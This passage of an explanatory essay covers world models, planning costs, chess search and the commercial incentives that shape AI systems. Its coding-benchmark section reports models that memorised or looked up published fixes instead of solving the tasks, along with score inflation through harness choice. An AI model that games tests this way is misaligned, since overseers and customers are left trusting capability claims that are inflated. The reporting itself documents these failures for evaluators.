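As the state rises from 0 to 1, that digit switches back and forth many times, so a graph of the policy has 2^(H+1) separate pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about 2.1 million for H = 20. The graph of how each action changes the state has at most three pieces. The graph of a network with one middle layer of d standard units has at most d + 1 pieces, so the network would need about 2.1 million units to represent the best policy for H = 20 exactly. Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

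An agent with a model can avoid storing all these pieces by trying out sequences of actions in the model. Planning k steps ahead reduces the number of pieces its stored values need by a factor of about 2ᵏ. But with two actions to choose from at each step, there are also 2ᵏ sequences to try. Planning ten steps ahead would cut storage by a factor of about 1,000, but a planner that tried every sequence would need about 1,000 times as much computing per decision. Unless the agent has a more efficient way to search, using the model replaces storage with computing at decision time.

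The theorem also depends on what counts as complicated. The rule "add 1 if digit H + 1 is 0" can be written in one line, but it is complicated for networks with a fixed number of layers, and only for them. Dong and colleagues note that a network with H layers could represent the values in such an environment by repeating the model's calculation, but they found such networks hard to train.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 1,000 random environments whose dynamics had at most four pieces. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When they generated environments with a method designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one such environment, a model-free network with 16,384 units did not find a near-optimal policy after a million attempts, but an agent that planned only three steps ahead with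 a learned model did.

Planning was less useful in realistic tasks. It helped a simulated humanoid robot considerably but did little in simpler simulations. Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic tasks whose best values were too complicated for a large network, and found none. In the tasks they tested, planning let the agent learn from less data but did not improve its final performance. A developer who compared only final scores would have had no reason to prefer the agent that planned.

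### Models that keep only what decisions need

A world model can also be more complicated than the best policy. Predicting how every leaf on a street will blow is much harder than driving down the street. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what affects its decisions.

Their definition uses a standard calculation from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. Let v(s) be the value of a situation s, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there. A model updates that value under a policy π by looking one step ahead:

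T_π[v](s) = average of r(s, a) + γ v(s′),

where a is the action the policy picks, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation according to the model, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both.

Suppose a bus in the town stops at the bakery on half its trips and at the café on the other half. The station is a five-minute walk from either stop. The hospital is three minutes from the bakery and nine from the café.

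| Model of the bus | Expected walk to the station | Expected walk to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Half bakery, half café (true) | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Always café | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Always bakery | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |

All three models are equivalent for an agent that only goes to the station, although two of them are wrong about half of the bus's stops. Once the agent also has to reach the hospital, only the true model gives the right values for both destinations.

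Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions always keeps the set of equivalent models the same or shrinks it, until only the true model is left. If there are S situations and A actions, and the set contains m independent policies and k independent value functions, the number of quantities still undetermined is at most

S(SA − mk).

In the town, S is 10,000 and A is 4. If we allowed any move to lead to any place with any probability, a model would contain about 400 million free numbers. Four independent policies and 100 independent value functions would leave up to 396 million of them undetermined. Increasing the number of value functions to 10,000, one for each destination, would determine them all, provided that no function is a weighted sum of the others. An agent with a narrow job can therefore use a very simple model, while an agent with a wide range of goals needs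 a complete one.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that fitting a limited model to observed transitions can miss a value-equivalent model even when one exists. A small model trained to predict everything may use its capacity on events that are common but irrelevant. They see value equivalence behind earlier successes such as MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model it has learned. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), repeats that a value-equivalent model can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

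This counts against expecting efficient systems to represent the world as people do. A delivery robot's simplest model might treat dogs and cats as the same, since both usually move out of its way, just as the minimal memory did not distinguish wolves from cats. Griffiths argued that limited computing leads people to reuse parts of earlier solutions, but it can also lead a system to discard distinctions that people keep, especially if the system has fewer goals than a person.

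### What search adds in chess

Chess programs are good for measuring how much computation planning takes and how much it improves play. Their programmers give them a perfect model, the rules of chess, which never change. The programs don't need to learn or repair this model, so the measurements isolate the computation needed to use it.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without searching through future moves. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates, at 0.05 seconds each, would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, using 128 of Google's TPU chips. The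 network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should therefore score about 9%. Against other programs on the same site, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games sooner than programs do, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more harm against programs.

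In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299. Stockfish was rated 2711 with the time limits used to make the training data, and 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position. The network's expected scores against these versions are about 9% and 2.5%.

The network also had some help from Stockfish, a chess program that searches. When the network was winning easily, it rated many moves equally and could switch between plans without finishing the game. If it gave each of its five best moves at least a 99% chance of winning, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them.

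The network took 57 milliseconds per move on average. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a rating of 2858, took 116 milliseconds with a search of 400 simulated continuations. It took about twice as long and was rated 559 points higher, though the programs also differ in their networks and training. Playing without search can still take a lot of computation if the network has to be very large to make up for it.

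Comparing the same network with and without search gives a cleaner measure. The results below come from Ruoss and colleagues and from *CHSM8* (2026), which tested a network called ChessLFM. The rows do not all use the same rating scale.

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Increase in time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 65 times |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 27 times |
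| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | About 30 times |

Search made every network much stronger, but better training can do the same. Without search, the three networks introduced in *CHSM8* scored between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM using search.

Additional search also helps an engine less the more it already does. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network with only 6.32 million parameters by self-play. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 2,456 with 100 searches per move. Each further tenfold increase added less, with ratings of 2,925 at 1,000 searches, 3,114 at 10,000 and 3,251 at 100,000. The last increase added 137 points, enough for an expected score of about 69% against the version with a tenth as many searches. Whether that gain justifies ten times the computing depends on how much winning matters.

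The strongest chess engines still search through possible moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. These ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

A more efficient network can also make search more effective. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each square of the board as a separate input and takes account of how pieces move. Without search, the transformer was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the network from Ruoss and colleagues, and it used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move instead of 427 billion. When used with search in Leela Chess Zero, it added more than 100 points to the engine's strength. Better intuition improved planning here because the search relies on the network to decide which moves to explore.

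### Planning in the physical world

A robot isn't given the rules of its environment, so it has to learn a model of it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions. The system could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It worked from pictures of the goal, without rewards or training for the particular tasks.

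As the town example would suggest, the system saved on training because one model served several goals and moving to a new laboratory required no new policy. However, it needed more computation when it acted. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, puts its planning time at about 16 seconds per action. Under comparable conditions, planning with a model that generates video took about four minutes per action. For a task with ten actions, that is under three minutes of planning instead of 40.

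V-JEPA 2 is faster partly because it predicts internal representations instead of pixels. Assran and colleagues explain that it can follow the path of a moving object without predicting the position of every blade of grass. This resembles value equivalence, except that V-JEPA 2 learns to keep whatever is predictable, whether or not it is needed for a task. Because the comparison is between two world models, it shows that a less detailed model takes less computation to use than a more detailed one, but not that either gives better results for its computation than a policy.

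Much of the remaining computation goes to testing many possible plans. In a common procedure called the cross-entropy method, the planner proposes random sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, keeps the best ones, and samples the next batch near them. *WA-JEPA* (2026) compares its own system with two planners that test 300 candidates per round and keep 30. On an object-pushing task, they run 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates per plan. WA-JEPA avoids most of this search by starting with a single, policy-like guess at the action sequence and using its world model's predictions to improve it.

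The usual alternative in robotics is to learn a policy from human demonstrations, which then needs little computation to choose each action. Zhu lists three weaknesses of this approach. The demonstrations have to cover the situations the robot will meet. Small errors can take the robot into situations that no demonstrator encountered, where it makes further errors. Finally, a robot that only imitates has no built-in way to do better than its demonstrators.

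Chess networks can have a similar weakness that an accuracy score can hide. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that training a network without search on a fixed set of positions improved its individual moves but made it much worse at whole games. A developer who selected chess networks by puzzle accuracy could choose the weaker player.

### Paying for the model during training

A developer can also use a model during training and leave it out of the finished system. Zhu describes agents that practise in a learned model and then act directly from the resulting policy. Similarly, in chess self-play, the program searches for a good move, and the network learns to predict which move the search will select. Braun's training run included an estimated 100 billion simulated continuations over 3.25 million games. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games in which an earlier version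 of Leela had searched 600 positions per move.

Ruoss and colleagues call this amortised planning, because the computing used for search is spread over all the moves the network will later make. By their figures, the version of Stockfish that labelled the training data takes about 1.5 seconds to choose a move, and the network saves a little under 1.5 seconds per move. If a second of computing counts equally for both programs, the network must choose about 520 million moves to save the 8,864 days of computing used for labelling. This estimate leaves out the computing used to train the network, which is still a weaker player than Stockfish.

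For a system with millions of users, 520 million decisions may not be many. High usage therefore favours doing the planning during training and selling the trained policy. A system built this way may contain no separate world model, even if its training depended on one. Its network could still do some planning internally. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and others that found evidence of learned look-ahead in one of Leela's networks.

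Amortised planning works especially well in chess because the rules stay the same. If a new rule stopped pawns from moving two squares on their first move, a programmer could change the move generator in a chess engine that uses search. The engine would immediately plan with the new rule, although its evaluation of positions would still be based on the old rules. The network from Ruoss and colleagues has no separate component for the rules, so its developers would have to retrain it with new estimates. Replacing all 15.3 billion estimates would take another 8,864 days of Stockfish computing time.

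## What do commercial incentives select for?

Whether a company builds planning into its product depends on what it can sell. Four kinds of selection shape a commercial AI system. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, developers choose between finished models, customers choose between products, and investors choose between companies.

| Selection by | Responds to | Can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The training objective | Errors on training examples |
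| Developers | Scores on benchmarks (standard tests) | Errors on the benchmark's examples |
| Customers | Price, speed and reliability | Errors in their own work |
| Investors | Growth | Customers arriving or leaving |

In the earlier dog-breed example, one network used a photographer's watermark to tell the breeds apart whenever a picture was blurred. Gradient descent will reinforce this shortcut as long as it helps on the training pictures. Developers will notice it only if their benchmark includes pictures from other sources. Customers will notice when the network mislabels their own pictures, and investors will notice when enough of those customers leave. Each stage can reveal shortcuts that the previous one missed because it brings in new cases.

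None of them would detect the stretched network, which gives every picture the same score as the original network does but chooses a different odd one out. The two networks also do the same number of calculations, so they cost the same to run.

### Coding scores and published answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and writes its own fix. Tests that the model can't see then check the result. OpenAI released the set in 2024, and developers began reporting their scores on it whenever they launched a model.

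OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark for this purpose. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem description left out. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

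About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement probably lay in the faulty problems.

Models could still gain on those problems if they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of it, for some problems.

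OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Software engineers put the share at 34.1%, including 9.4% whose main fault was lenient tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Together, these lenient tasks and the 65.9% that the engineers did not fault make up 75.3% of the benchmark, so a model that scored 80.3% must also have passed some tasks with over-strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. It could have done that by luck, by guessing what the tests' author wanted, or by knowing the original fix.

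Some models looked up the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes coding software, in which Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

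Out of every 100 tasks, the model had retrieved the answers to about 55, but it solved only 14 fewer when it could no longer retrieve them. If its other results stayed the same, it could solve about three-quarters of the retrieved tasks on its own. So the models had improved a great deal, but the scores alone were not enough to tell how much. A score might rise because a model better represents how a program behaves or because it has seen more of the answers, and choosing models by score rewards both equally.

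### One model, two scores

Scores can also rise without any change to the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses, the software that runs the model and controls what it can remember. The benchmark's standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condensed long conversations.

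| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

All six runs used the same trained weights, so what Astra had learned about the world was the same in each. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at every turn, much as the taxi network with a good map still failed when it lost track of its position. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and its oldest messages were summarized instead of deleted.

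OpenAI advertised the higher figure on its *GPT‑6 Astra* launch page. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI also changed five published scores after the launch. The published share of answers in which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

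Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for a company rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told reporters that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version and test conditions are still changing. Choosing the best run raises the reported score even if the company doesn't intend to inflate it. If repeated runs of one model vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of ten will be about 3 points above the model's true average.

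Selecting by score on ARC-AGI-3 nevertheless probably does favour world models, because a player does well by predicting what its moves will do, across many games with many steps. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. With the harness that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. In a third set-up, where it could write and run programs, it wrote a simulator of a maze game with moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened.

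These notes and programs are world models in the sense used here. They also have separate parts for objects and rules, which makes their structure somewhat human-like. But they are Astra's written output, so they don't show how its internal activity is organised. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the games capture the complexity of the real world.

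TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to completing every level. Strands Agents, which makes a competing harness, claims 99.95% with the same model. If a harness's memory and tools can raise a model's score this much, a developer may find it easier to improve those than the model's representations. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell harnesses as products.

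### The pressure to be cheap

Customers pay for every answer, so they have a direct interest in efficiency, which can come from using fewer tokens as well as from a lower price per token. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times as much as Sol. But according to TNW, its cost per task is only 75% higher, which suggests that Astra needs about 30% fewer tokens per task (1.75 / 2.5 = 0.7).

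Developers have two common ways to make an existing ability cheaper to run. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to copy a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, 8% of being a dog and 2% of being a truck. One student gives the same probabilities, and another swaps those for dog and truck. The loss is −Σ p log₂ q, where p is the target probability of each answer and q is the student's.

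| Student's probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Loss with the label "cat" | Loss with the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.15 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 90%, 2%, 8% | 0.15 bits | 0.66 bits |

Unlike a label, the teacher's probabilities train the student to rank some wrong answers above others, such as "dog" above "truck". Distillation can therefore pass on some of a teacher's human-like geometry, as it did for the AligNet students. But Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly equal output probabilities and very different representations, so distillation doesn't guarantee this. Developers may also train a student only on text that the teacher wrote, which doesn't include the probabilities of the words the teacher didn't choose. And a student learns how its teacher behaves only on the inputs its developers picked, so it may not match the teacher on unfamiliar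 ones.

The other method is to store each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Suppose a network watches short videos and calls something an animal if

5.2 × movement + 0.4 × breathing − 0.2

is above zero, where movement and breathing are each 1 or 0. Rounding to whole numbers leaves 5 × movement. A running dog still counts as an animal, but a sleeping dog's score drops from 0.2 to 0, so it no longer does. If sleeping animals make up 1% of the test, accuracy falls by one percentage point, although the network now gets every sleeping animal wrong. In practice, developers rescale weights before rounding them, which usually does less damage.

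A cheaper model can therefore keep most of its score but lose a distinction that people make. It may still look about as brain-like as before, as most of the compressed language models did in the study by Oota and colleagues. In vision, predictions of monkey neuron activity stopped improving at TResNet, a network designed to run fast on graphics chips, but one network isn't enough evidence that efficiency was the cause.

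Demand for cheaper ways to run AI models is strong enough to support businesses that supply them. In August, AMD (2026) announced that it would buy Taalas, which makes specialised chips for running trained models. Decart, an Israeli start-up, first demonstrated Oasis, a game-like world that a model generated as the player moved through it. Oasis needed so much hardware that Decart had to build its own tools to make it cheaper to run. Economyup's *Word model e world model* reports that investors now want those tools more than the virtual worlds. Anthropic negotiated to buy Decart for about $6 billion and then withdrew, while a reported $7 billion offer from Amazon is unconfirmed.

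### Simulators for sale and models inside agents

A lot of money is nonetheless going into world models, but the companies involved define the term differently. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) describes three types distinguished by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet. Renderers produce convincing pictures of a world, simulators reproduce its physical structure accurately enough to train robots in, and planners work out what an agent should do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the term for whatever lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions.

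A company can sell renderers and simulators as products, but a planner's world model has to be inside the agent, and the customer sees only what the agent does. Li considers renderers the most commercially viable type today, though a renderer's output can look right while getting the physics wrong. Her example is a video of beautiful flames that could not exist. People who pay for such a video are also selecting for an output, in this case one that looks plausible to people.

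Li's company, World Labs, raised $1 billion early in 2026. The investors included AMD, Nvidia and the design-software company Autodesk, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on the round. World Labs sells Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* that AMD agreed on 28 September to buy the company for $8.2 billion in shares. Li said she founded World Labs because language alone is not enough to build AI on, since the universe consists of things and not words.

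AMD had different reasons for buying World Labs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that the company needs to understand how models are evolving in order to design chips for them. World Labs (2026) likewise gives getting "closer to the hardware" as a reason for the sale. Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist* quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the deal "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play". So the price is good evidence that a chipmaker expects world models to matter, but weak evidence that customers are paying much for them now.

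LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is further from having customers. It raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that it had neither a product nor a research result. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, argues that world models, unlike chatbots, can predict the results of actions and plan sequences of them. According to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026), the first uses are likely to be in factories and hospitals. LeBrun warned against expecting quick products or revenue, and predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds (both quoted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In September, his co-founder Michael Rabbat still had no product plans to announce, according to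 Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

The clearest signs of paying customers come from film, advertising and other media. Germanidis claims in *Runway* that the company Runway added more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in a single quarter. Runway sponsored the essay, and its co-chief executive co-wrote it. The figure covers the whole company, which is known mainly for making videos. Inc. Russia reports that Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services run projects on Reactor, a start-up that hosts world models and has raised $74 million. Reactor now also targets robotics, where generated scenes could replace some of the slow work of building simulations by hand.

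Google has released a preview of Project Genie, which generates worlds that respond to a user's actions, and Nvidia develops a family of open models called Cosmos. Nvidia has also invested in World Labs, AMI Labs and Reactor. It sells the chips that such models run on, so it could gain as their use grows, even if none of the three companies made a profit.

The two kinds of world model may also be built from the same network. Runway uses one network, trained mainly on video, as the starting point for its video products and for Praxis-1, a model that controls robots. If this works well, people who pay for realistic video will have helped pay for the world models inside robots. But the changes to the network that would satisfy video customers could still differ from those that would help a robot.

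### Where a world model pays

Cost is the main obstacle. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* that Odyssey 2, a world model that generates video, needs one Nvidia H200 chip for every user. An H200 can cost $40,000. If it ran continuously for four years, the chip would cost about $1.14 an hour, before electricity and other expenses. Customers have to value the result enough to cover such costs.

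Suppose one agent acts directly and another uses a world model to check each step before taking it. A wrong answer to a single question costs the customer 10 cents' worth of time, while a failed 100-step task costs $20 to fix.

| | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per step | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Success per step | 99% | 99.9% |
| Total cost of one question, with failures | 1.1 cents | 3.0 cents |
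| Chance of completing 100 steps | 37% | 90% |
| Total cost of a 100-step task, with failures | $13.68 | $4.90 |

Customers get much better value from the direct agent on single questions and from the planning agent on long tasks. This agrees with the theorem that an agent needs no world model for goals it achieves in one step. The example assumes that the second agent is reliable because it plans. If better training or an automatic check could provide the same reliability at a lower price, customers would choose that instead.

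In the market for summaries, drafts and other short answers, the pressure to be cheap is probably stronger. Discussing a Goldman Sachs report in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, Lichtenberg (2026) similarly concludes that the lack of a world model hardly matters in today's main office uses but becomes a serious barrier in physical settings. Lichtenberg counts writing code among the office uses. That seems right for a few lines of code, but an agent that changes a large program over many steps has to keep track of what each change does.

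The two pressures are most evenly matched in the market for long software tasks. A customer can check whether the finished program runs, which makes a model of the program valuable, but harnesses can supply part of that model through notes and tests. Gains on long tasks also don't always carry over to other tests. TNW reports that Astra's rating for long office tasks rose by about 80 Elo points on one independent ranking, while its rating on a test that weights tasks by economic value fell by about as much.

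The pressure towards a world model should be strongest for robots and vehicles, because their failures are expensive and they will often meet situations that nobody demonstrated to them. They also have to act in time, which rules out the slowest planners. At the moment, though, investors do most of the selecting in this market. They can fund a research company for years before any customer finds out whether its robots work, and until then they have to judge it by its founders and demonstrations.

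### Does anyone pay for human-likeness?

A world model can pay for itself without being human-like. Customers might still want human-likeness for its own sake, most directly in systems that predict what people will do. The Goldman Sachs report describes simulations in which AI agents with goals, memories and incentives stand in for competitors, markets or company boards. Such a simulation is accurate only if its agents behave as people do.

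Even so, a simulation can produce accurate totals without human-like reasons. If 60% of commuters take the train and 40% the bus, a simulation that assigns people at random in those proportions will match today's figures. It will fail to predict the effect of doubling train fares unless it takes account of price as commuters do. A buyer who tests such predictions against real changes would favour systems that use the same evidence as people, which matching today's figures doesn't require. But the bank's paper presents these simulations as a way to explore plausible futures, not as forecasts, and customers who use them that way may never find out which simulation was right.

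People who use a chatbot for company also want something human-like, but they judge it by its conversation. Their preferences seem to be no better than test scores as a guide to a model's internal representations. In the study by Shen and colleagues, language models' similarity to the brain correlated more strongly with their combined test scores than with their ranking by people's preferences.

Human-likeness can also have commercial value when it improves performance on other tasks. For example, a shop that wants to sort photographs into its own categories, with one example of each, would benefit from a network that already groups objects as people do. The AligNet student models usually improved at tasks of this kind, and a developer could sell that improvement without mentioning human-likeness.

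A bank or a hospital may want decisions that its staff can follow and check, and might accept a less efficient method to get them. People solving the Rubik's cube make a similar trade when they accept extra moves in return for clear subgoals. But a system's readable explanation might not describe how it made the decision. If a lending system's explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant's income was too low, the bank can test the explanation by raising the income on the application and seeing whether the decision changes.
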